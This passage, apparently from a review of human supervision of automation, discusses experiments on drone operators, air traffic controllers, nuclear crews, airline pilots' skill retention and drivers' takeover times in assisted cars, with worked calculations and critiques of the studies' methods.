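If overload comes from several drones needing attention at once, it seems sensible to warn the operator in advance. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with four versions of their display, each used by three people. The first showed the table of times, and the second showed the coloured timeline. The third used the same timeline but highlighted periods when several drones would be busy at once, and suggested which target to postpone. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator, who had up to 30 seconds' notice, vetoed the action.

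In the busy mission, the people who had the forecast did worst, although the researchers had expected it to help. They tried to remove clashes from the whole schedule, up to 15 minutes ahead, even though the plan changed every two or three minutes on average. To postpone a target they had to ask permission, which they were unlikely to get at short notice, and some kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited. Postponing one target also shifted the arrival times at later ones, so resolving one clash could create another.

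People with the same timeline but no highlighting asked for fewer postponements, which suggests that the highlighting led people to focus on the future schedule. But each version had only three participants, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference. Only the difference between the forecast and the fourth version was statistically significant, and the versions did not differ significantly in the quieter mission.

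The fourth version, management by exception, produced the highest scores but left people little spare attention, since they answered messages about as slowly as those with the plain table. Across all four versions, participants destroyed eight targets they had been ordered to leave alone, seven of them in the busy mission. According to the study's summary, such errors were more common under management by exception, but the study's statistical test found no significant difference between versions.

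In earlier work reviewed by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, Ruff and colleagues found the reverse. With up to four drones, management by consent gave better performance, awareness and trust than management by exception. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because none of the four versions in the later experiment was true management by consent. The forecasting version only made suggestions, which the operator still had to carry out. Requiring consent also does not guarantee that people check what they approve. In another experiment in the same review, operators got used to accepting the drones' usually correct proposals and attacked more things that were not targets.

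### Four hours with little to do

Many real drone missions are long and quiet. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised a group of largely self-scheduling vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, they were distracted almost half the time, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task as the hours passed.

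Some operators performed well despite being distracted. The best performer concentrated for most of the session, but the second-best was distracted for almost a third of it and scored only 1 per cent less. He returned to the task often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

The experiment does not show that distraction improved performance, although MIT News reported that operators "performed better, with a little distraction". The researchers did not assign some participants to be distracted and others to concentrate, so people who could do the job with less attention may have felt free to look away. A thesis on the same experiment, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), found that people who gave the task more undivided attention generally performed better, especially at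 tracking targets. The cautious conclusion is that some people can do this job well with regular glances, as the sampling models would predict for a system that changes slowly.

Hart also found that people kept themselves much busier than the task required, and for a similar share of the time whether the system needed them every 10 minutes or every 30. This extra activity was associated with better results in searching for and destroying targets, but it interfered with the automation's own tracking. The bored participants did better in some respects and worse in others than participants in an earlier experiment at moderate workload, which is further reason to doubt that performance always drops at the low-workload end of the hump-shaped curve.

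Regular alerts could help a distracted operator refocus on the task. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which each participant did two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but may not suit those who could concentrate without them. An employer would therefore need to know which kind of operator was on duty, or use a system that adjusts to the person.

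It is still unclear how much the experiments themselves cause operators' attention to lapse. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a disagreement among psychologists about this. Peter Hancock blames the typical laboratory display, which bores people, gives them no sense of control, and may not resemble real workplaces. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes lapses more likely because it turns operators into monitors, however good the display is. The four-hour missions offer some support for Warm's view, since the participants' attention faded even though they had a detailed map, moving targets and real choices.

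### Showing the automation's reasons

An operator who has looked away must then judge the computer's proposal quickly. One remedy, which researchers call transparency, is to have the computer show why it prefers a plan and how sure it is. In six of the experiments covered by *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, participants responded to the automation's proposals. Some chose between plans for defending a base with air, land and sea vehicles, and others had to find the proposals that broke a rule they had been given.

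Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran one of the base-defence experiments. Their software offered two plans for each mission and recommended one. In three of the eight missions the recommendation was wrong because the software lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants saw the plans alone, the plans with reasons, or the plans with both reasons and uncertainties. The more they saw, the more often they accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise.

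Earlier experiments had found that operators made better decisions but took longer to respond and had more work to do. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019), in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, also warn that the extra information may add to the operator's workload. Even a small delay matters when one operator supervises many drones. In the earlier example with a basic fan-out of five, spending ten more seconds on each drone to read an explanation would reduce the fan-out to four.

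The value of that trade depends on how often the computer is wrong. When three recommendations in eight were bad, explanations could expose many errors. If only one in a hundred were bad, the operator would read 99 explanations of good recommendations for every bad one, and would probably soon stop reading them.

### Commanding a group

All of these operators dealt with vehicles individually at least some of the time. In a swarm, the operator gives one order to a group, and software assigns each drone its task. The munitions in the table above come close to this, since they chose among themselves which one would attack.

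The largest trials were the field exercises of OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, that aimed to develop large swarms of air and ground robots for use in towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, used body sensors to estimate the workload of a person commanding more than 100 robots. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander could still complete the missions. Because the trials used real robots outdoors, the result is stronger evidence than one from a simulated swarm. But the workload estimates do not measure what the commander failed to notice.

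When an operator commands drones in groups, the fan-out formula counts groups instead of individual drones. If a group of 20 drones works for 120 seconds on one order and the next order takes 30 seconds to give, the operator can run five groups, or 100 drones. Each order takes as long as it would for a single drone but directs 20, so a mistaken order also affects 20 drones.

The advantage disappears when drones need help individually. Suppose each of the 100 drones has a problem once every two hours that takes the operator a minute to solve. The operator would face a problem every 72 seconds and spend 83 per cent of their time solving them, not counting the time needed to give orders. Grouping the drones does not reduce this work. A large swarm is manageable only if it can handle most individual failures by itself, for example by sending the faulty drone home and sharing out its work.

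The alternative is to add operators, but they then have to coordinate with each other. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to study how the work of coordinating grows when several people share several remotely piloted aircraft.

### What a simulated mission leaves out

The four-drone mission ran about four times faster than real time, to fit a strike of several hours into 30 minutes. That kept participants busy, but it removed the long waits in which real operators lose track of the mission. Hart's four-hour sessions were more realistic, although the missions they simulated last 8 to 12 hours. Most participants also had no more than a few hours' training, and their mistakes, such as hitting the wrong target, harmed no one.

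Simulations also tend to assume that one person can do the whole job. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) draw on interviews with 27 experts on unmanned systems and point out that a future supervisor would have to combine work then done by two or three people. The experts' existing displays did not meet their needs even for one vehicle, and an earlier attempt to have crews fly several Predator drones at once had limited success.

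Real drones also break down in ways that a scenario may not include. Cook and Smallman cite an accident rate of 9.31 per 100,000 flight hours for the US Air Force's three largest types of drone, about three times the average for its whole fleet. In the four-drone simulation, a drone with a system failure only had to return to base, and the operator could order it there with one button.

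## Experiments with air traffic controllers, pilots and control-room crews

Some weaknesses of supervisors only show up in professionals, because students who have just learned a task have no long-practised skills to lose, no habits from years of quiet shifts, and no regular colleagues to catch their mistakes. Airline captains and licensed reactor operators are hard to recruit for simulator experiments, so many of the experiments have fewer than 30 participants.

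### The controller's loop and its aids

An en-route air traffic controller, who handles aircraft between airports, works from a screen showing each aircraft's position, height and speed. The main job is to foresee conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close to each other, typically within both five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft at the same height, 80 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at 480 knots each, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. They will be too close in (80 − 5) ÷ 16 minutes, or about four minutes and 40 seconds. In that time the controller has to notice the conflict, choose a new heading or height for one aircraft, tell the pilot, hear the instruction read back, and check that the aircraft turns or changes height.

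Software can help with each step. Trajectory prediction uses the flight plan, speed and wind to estimate where each flight will be. A conflict alert compares the predicted paths and warns of any that come too close. Trial planning lets the controller test a new route on the screen before sending it, and data link carries the instruction to the cockpit as text instead of speech.

Predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. If the software has an aircraft's speed wrong by 10 knots, its predicted position is off by a third of a mile after two minutes and by more than three miles after twenty. A detector that predicts far ahead must therefore raise false alarms or miss some conflicts.

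In *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) expected data link text messages to draw controllers' eyes away from the radar in heavy traffic. They proposed giving feedback through more than one sense and showing more information about each predicted conflict, and concluded that integrated automation improved conflict detection.

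Control centres routinely use conflict alerts, trajectory prediction and data link. Software that resolves conflicts is still mostly limited to simulators, where researchers have tried several ways of dividing the work between it and the controller.

### Controllers who only watch

In the 1990s, aviation planners developed Free Flight, a concept in which pilots would choose more of their own routes and controllers would mostly monitor them. Willems and Truitt suspected that this change would weaken controllers' awareness, memory and vigilance, so they set up an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, described in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (1999).

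In 2001 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested 18 controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, comparing active control with passive monitoring in moderate and heavy traffic. The controllers detected conflicts less well when traffic was heavy and when they only monitored, so professional training did not remove the disadvantage of monitoring. One possible reason is that a controller who has just told a flight to climb remembers where it is going. Another is that a controller who only monitors has less information, because aircraft can change course without asking. Displaying pilots' intentions would help with the missing information but not with memory.

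Four years later, Metzger and Parasuraman reported two experiments in which experienced controllers used an aid that detected conflicts. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. One conflict is too few to estimate an error rate, but the result resembles the omissions that Skitka found among students.

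Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right. Suppose that controllers alone detect 90 per cent of conflicts. With the aid, they detect 99 per cent of the conflicts it announces but only 60 per cent of those it misses. If the aid announces a share *r* of all conflicts, it improves detection overall when

0.99*r* + 0.60(1 − *r*) > 0.90

which means that *r* must be above about 77 per cent. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why an imperfect aid can still be useful, and why a result from one missed conflict cannot settle whether to install it.

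*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* reports an experiment with an aid that suggested how to resolve conflicts. Its 24 participants worked with reliable advice, with unreliable advice and with none. The advice improved performance and reduced workload, even when it was imperfect, and did not reduce situation awareness. Participants trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it as much as before. This contrasts with the 2005 result, perhaps because people can work out where to look from advice about a known conflict but not from a detector's silence.

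Working controllers may gain less. In a US simulation, 12 en-route controllers tried a tool that proposed a solution as soon as they began to enter an instruction. The tool did not change their workload or the time and distance aircraft flew in their sector. A skilled controller may already have chosen a solution by the time the computer offers one.

Management by exception also raises the problem of when to step in. For *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods taught controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers the rules of a future system in which aircraft had more freedom and the controller handled exceptions. A controller who intervenes early may restrict a flight that would have sorted out the problem itself, but waiting for proof leaves less time to find a solution and get it to the cockpit, and each minute of delay matters more when two aircraft are closing faster.

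Another approach is to divide the traffic between automation and controller by flight instead of by task. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) tested this in an experiment. In principle, the controller still has some traffic to handle actively, which should help with the passivity that Metzger and Parasuraman found. This approach also creates mixed conflicts, between an automated flight and one that the controller is handling, so the design needs a clear rule for which one has to move.

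### Does more automation make failures worse?

The controllers' results suggest that automation helps while it works but hurts when it fails. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies aviation, calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. He describes it in a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021). Each increase in the degree of automation is supposed to improve routine performance and lower workload, but also to reduce awareness and make recovery from failure worse.

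In a 2000 experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley, people operated a telerobot, a robot controlled from a distance, at several levels of automation. Higher levels generally went with better routine performance and less workload, but with lower awareness and worse performance after the automation failed.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others in a meta-analysis. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, then compared the two rankings using a correlation called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

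tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Three levels of automation make three pairs. If two pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Tau is 1 if the score rose with every increase in automation and −1 if it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Telerobot experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
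| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | +0.32 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | −0.41 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | −0.78 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −0.63 |

The averages are all in the predicted direction, though the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. They do not measure how large the effects were, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. Onnasch and colleagues also treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, which means they could have counted a real effect in a small experiment as no effect.

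The trade-off looked sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six tested what happened after a complete breakdown, and both were run by the same three researchers, two of whom also wrote the meta-analysis. Even so, the result supports keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over.

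It is much less clear whether this applies to professionals. All but four of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed those four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and found little sign of the trade-off. One of the four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one, Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment, measured performance after a breakdown, and the meta-analysis recorded it as showing no effect on any measure.

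That entry is hard to reconcile with Metzger and Parasuraman's results. Their controllers benefited from the reliable aid and detected the conflict better without the imperfect one. The ranking method may not have captured this because it was designed to compare degrees of automation, while they mainly compared having an aid with not having one. The meta-analysis's evidence from professionals is therefore better described as limited than as negative.

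### The nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the working of a whole nuclear plant. A computer system guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system under four conditions, ranging from manual work to highly automated procedures. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled a failure.

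Their conclusion was that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The automation never failed. The failure was a valve that would not close, and the computer system kept working throughout.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings mattered most. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open.
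- When the operators rated their own difficulties with being out of the loop, the ratings supported the lumberjack effect.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment could not compare it with performance in a failure.

The first objection seems to rule out the broadest reading of the result, because an experiment in which the automation keeps working cannot show how people recover when it stops. The experiment can still show plant designers that more automated procedures need not make operators worse at dealing with broken equipment.

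The small number of crews also matters more for some findings than for others. Suppose that high automation harms recovery, and that six crews out of eight do worse with it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that bad about one time in seven, so the researchers would have to report no significant effect. If all eight crews handled a failure correctly, the true share of crews that would mishandle it could still be as high as 31 per cent. But the small sample does not explain why awareness went up, and the validity of that finding depends on how well the study measured awareness.

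Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, anticipated some of this criticism when presenting four nuclear simulator studies, including this one. They pointed out that similar methods had detected expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory, and that the awareness measure had responded to differences between scenarios. This shows that the measure can detect some differences, but it does not answer Wickens and colleagues' point that knowing what is important differs from knowing the plant's current state.

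Another possible explanation is that crews and written procedures protect individuals from their lapses. If one operator loses track, a colleague may notice, and the procedure lists what to check next. In an earlier experiment from the same presentation, participants worked alone with automated procedures in a French simulator. Automation made their routine work more efficient but had no effect on their handling of failures, their awareness or their workload, so teamwork cannot be the whole explanation. But most of these participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and use of the computer system was optional.

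In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers expected the operators to fall out of the loop, and searched performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews for signs of this. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

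The fourth study raised doubts about the ranking itself. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment. They counted how often automatic devices acted, how long they were active, and how often operators worked by hand. They could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing which figures they combined. This supports Johnson and colleagues' point that a single level describes a whole system poorly, because a plant has many automatic devices and they are not all active at once. Several airlines also told pilots to think in fixed levels of automation, but dropped the policy because pilots switch each cockpit system on or off separately.

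Jamieson and Skraaning did not accept the five objections. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), they kept their sceptical conclusion and continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. In 2024 they examined what "automation failure" means and, starting from airline accidents, proposed a classification of the ways automation fails. This might help the two sides agree on the next experiment, since they could at least specify in advance what has to fail. One commentator also recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support the absence of an effect, rather than merely failing to detect one.

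For now, the lumberjack effect is a reasonable expectation when one person is doing a simple task and the automation suddenly stops. Nobody has shown that it holds for trained crews, and the nuclear experiment differs too much from the laboratory ones to show that it does not.

### What pilots forget

Skill loss takes years to develop, so researchers can learn little about it by testing students. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand, both with and without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. A copilot carried out orders but gave no advice.

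The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. During arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned height in 10 per cent of cases when flying by hand, compared with 2 per cent on autopilot. They had more trouble with speed during a missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. In one of the two manual conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

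The pilots' thinking skills were worse. They had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts, without the computer that normally tracks the route. All but one could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven of the 16 misjudged where to abandon the landing by two miles or more, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

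Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that warns of them. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but many then failed to act. With a faulty altimeter, five of the 16 never looked at the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. Fourteen lowered the nose in response, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning four times or more.

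These results support Bainbridge's worry about operators losing track of the process more than her worry about manual skill. Mind-wandering may help explain why. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the navigation computer was in use and 5 per cent when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate themselves. With 16 pilots, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the weaker ones may already have been weaker then.

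Other studies are less reassuring about hand flying. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a landing approach flown by hand from basic instruments. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did.

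The result probably differs from Casner's partly because the two studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted large errors, such as straying by more than 300 feet, while the 2016 study averaged how far pilots drifted from the ideal path. A pilot can become noticeably less precise without making a large error. A sample of 126 is also much more likely to reveal a modest decline than a sample of 16. The comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots does not isolate the effect of automation, because long-haul crews make only a few flights a month and so have fewer take-offs and landings to practise on, whatever equipment they use.

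*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a US transport department study that ran from 2022 to 2024, compared three groups of eight airline pilots: one current, one that had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and one that had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. The skills of collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed more likely to suffer than those of planning, predicting or communicating. Knowledge of the automation, including how the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system work together, was the most likely to fade. So a supervisor can get out of practice at supervising as well as at doing the job by hand. Time away from flying did not explain all of the decline, and the groups were too small to show how fast each skill fades.

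Practice is the usual remedy, but Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots do not fly by hand on ordinary flights because they fear triggering the airline's data monitoring, which flags unusual flying. Monitoring meant to make flights safer can therefore discourage the practice that pilots need for flights on which the automation fails. Most of those surveyed valued practice on real flights, and the report calls simulator training alone insufficient. At one large airline, 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder excessively, swinging it back and forth, after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, but this doesn't show a decline without earlier figures for the same pilots.

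## Driver assistance: takeover experiments and evidence from the road

Airline pilots train to take over from an autopilot, and they usually have a colleague beside them and enough altitude to give them time to respond. Most drivers have none of these advantages, and they may have only a few seconds to respond to an obstacle on a motorway.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 1, the car controls either its speed or its steering. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road and deal with anything the system misses, which makes the driver a supervisor. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may read, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its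 permitted area or conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

A Level 3 car has to recognise its limits in time to request a takeover, whereas a Level 2 car may drive without warning towards an obstacle it has not detected. Most experiments have tested how people respond to a request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, and 486 of the 520 average takeover times it collected came from conditions with a takeover request. The results therefore apply better to Level 3 than to the Level 2 systems that most supervising drivers use.

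### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading a magazine when the car detects a slow lorry ahead and asks for help. The driver has to go through six steps:

1. **Notice.** The driver hears a chime or feels the seat vibrate.
2. **Look.** Their eyes move from the page to the road.
3. **Understand.** They see that the lorry is slow and that another car is coming up in the next lane.
4. **Decide.** They choose to brake instead of changing lanes.
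5. **Act.** They put down the magazine, move their hands and feet to the controls, and brake.
6. **Stabilise.** They settle the car at a steady speed and position.

Some steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still scanning the road. Most studies measure takeover time only up to the first braking or steering movement, which leaves out the last step. Schwarz cites data suggesting that after highly automated driving, people may need about 15 seconds to take back control of the car and up to 40 seconds to steady it fully.

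A fast first reaction also doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, had 25 people take over in a simulator as they approached a slow vehicle. The seat vibrated in every trial. In some trials a display also painted a free lane green or put a red barrier beside an occupied one, and in others an arrow showed the driver what to do. None of the displays made the first reaction faster, but with the coloured lane or the arrow, more people chose correctly between braking and changing lanes.

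The controls can also confuse drivers. In the Tesla used in one motorway study, pressing the brake switched off both automatic steering and speed control, whereas turning the wheel switched off only the steering. A driver who turned the wheel and assumed that both systems were off would be making a mode error.

### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured takeovers without an emergency. Their 26 participants sat in a stationary Jaguar with a motorway projected around them while the simulated car drove at 70 miles an hour. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to take back control or told them automation was available again. They took over by pressing a button on a tablet, and could wait until they felt safe. They monitored the car during one drive and read *National Geographic* during another.

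Drivers took a median of 4.46 seconds to take over control when monitoring and 6.06 seconds when reading, according to Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The longest came from the monitoring drive, so reading cannot explain all of the slow responses.

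Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, then had 12 people drive a Tesla with Autopilot on two English motorways. The median takeover time fell to 3.08 seconds and the longest to 15.41 seconds. Drivers may have responded faster because they were in real traffic, but they also had extra driver training and could take over with the pedals, the wheel or a stalk beside it, which is easier than finding a button on a screen.

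The researchers report a correlation of 0.97 between the simulator and motorway times, and conclude that simulators are a valid tool for this research. However, they sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and almost any two lists in ascending order correlate strongly. The correlation shows that the two sets of times are spread similarly, but it cannot show that a person who is slow in the simulator is also slow on the road, especially since different people took part.

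Across the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the average takeover took 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual groups ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of what causes the differences.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
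|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Looking at a task without holding anything | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Request by sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |
| Request by vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

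The figures for closed eyes, sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. The improvement on a second takeover matters for interpreting the other results, because many experiments include several takeovers within an hour, while a driver on the road may go weeks without one.

Drivers who have more time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover may be a careful one. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low average takeover time as a design target. They recommend training drivers to take over and prohibiting handheld tasks if a takeover request could be urgent.

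### Why an average makes a poor warning time

If a car gives the median driver just enough warning, half of all takeovers will come too late. The slowest responses determine the risk of a crash, and averages don't show them. Some studies also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes the average response seem faster than it was. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot be used to set a safe warning time.

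Eriksson, Banks and Stanton suggest designing for the 5th to the 95th percentile of takeover times, as seat designers do for body size. One takeover in 20 would still be slower than the design allows, so a commuter who takes over twice every working day would exceed the limit about once every two weeks.

A car can easily give a much longer warning of a predictable event, such as a motorway exit that a map shows several minutes ahead. Warning of a stopped lorry that early is harder because of the distance involved. At 70 miles an hour the car covers about 220 metres in 7 seconds, but to give the slowest participant the necessary 25.7 seconds, the car's sensors would have to identify the lorry from about 800 metres away.

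A Level 3 car needs a safe fallback for when the driver doesn't take over. Under United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after issuing a takeover request before it starts a risk-minimising manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. A late response then leads to an unnecessary stop more often than to a crash, although stopping on a motorway is also dangerous.

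Designers also must not base ordinary handovers on emergency experiments. The University of Southampton researchers warn that a lead time such as seven seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily.

Tests with professional drivers can mislead designers in the same way. Google reported in 2015 that its test drivers had responded to 272 failures of its prototypes on public roads, taking 0.84 seconds on average. Unlike most car owners, these drivers were paid to watch for failures. Even professionals can stop paying attention, as one did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

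### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

A Level 2 driver who is looking at the road may still fail to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this for Volvo on a track. In two of the experiments, 76 people supervised an apparently self-driving car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The vehicle in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a rubbish bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car. Their car neither braked nor warned the driver.

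Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. They had all received instructions about the system's limits and reminders to look at the road whenever their attention wandered.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos to see when each driver reacted. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, disappeared behind the leading vehicle, and reappeared with about three seconds left. Some drivers hit it without putting their hands on the wheel. Requiring others to hold the wheel throughout did not make them respond earlier.

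Nearly all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may report high trust to explain the crash. The setting may also have encouraged them to wait, because a driver on a test track with experimenters in the back has some reason to think that the car will stop or that nothing serious will happen if it doesn't.

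Even so, the result shows a limit of gaze monitoring, which can confirm that a driver is looking at an obstacle but not that they realise they have to brake. Gaze can still help identify drivers at risk earlier in a journey, since 70 per cent of those who crashed had given the road little visual attention during the preceding half hour.

Even when drivers do respond to a hazard, expecting the car to handle it may delay them. In the simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people began to brake or steer significantly later when using hands-off automation than when driving manually. Most acted in anticipation of the hazard when they drove manually.

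### Where drivers look on real roads

Naturalistic studies use in-car cameras to record people on ordinary journeys. In a 2021 study, Morando and colleagues at MIT used this method to examine 290 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot. They reported that drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time before switching it off than afterwards, particularly when looking down or at the centre screen.

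The length of each glance matters because a sudden hazard leaves little time to respond. Eriksson's thesis cites a simulator experiment in which drivers with automated speed and steering took an average of 2.48 seconds to brake after a failure. If a hazard appears three seconds ahead, such a driver can look away for only about half a second after it appears and still start braking before reaching it.

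Attention may also fall as people get used to the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to study volunteers who drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Those with a Volvo Level 2 system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Only ten people drove the Volvo, so the exact increase is uncertain.

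In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, Banks and colleagues analysed video from the English motorway drives described above. They saw signs of complacency and over-trust, even though a safety driver sat beside each participant.

These studies are more reliable evidence of what drivers do than of what the automation causes. Drivers tend to use assistance on easy stretches of road, where they might look away more anyway. Comparing the seconds before and after they switch it off does not solve this problem, because they often switch it off when the road requires more attention. As Moray argued about complacency, a long glance away does not by itself prove that someone checked too rarely. But drivers have less freedom to look away than the drone operators who managed well with occasional glances, because a car can reach an obstacle within seconds.

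### Do assisted cars crash less?

In their paper on the motorway drives, Eriksson and colleagues quote Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying in 2016 that having Autopilot on halved the probability of an accident, which he defined as a crash in which an airbag went off. Even if the count was accurate, the comparison does not show that Autopilot prevented crashes, because people use Autopilot on different roads from those where they drive by hand.

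Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles elsewhere, whether or not the system is on. If people do 90 per cent of their assisted driving on motorways but only 30 per cent of their manual driving, the assisted miles average 1.3 crashes per million and the manual miles 3.1. Comparing these averages would suggest that the system prevents 58 per cent of crashes, even though it has no effect.

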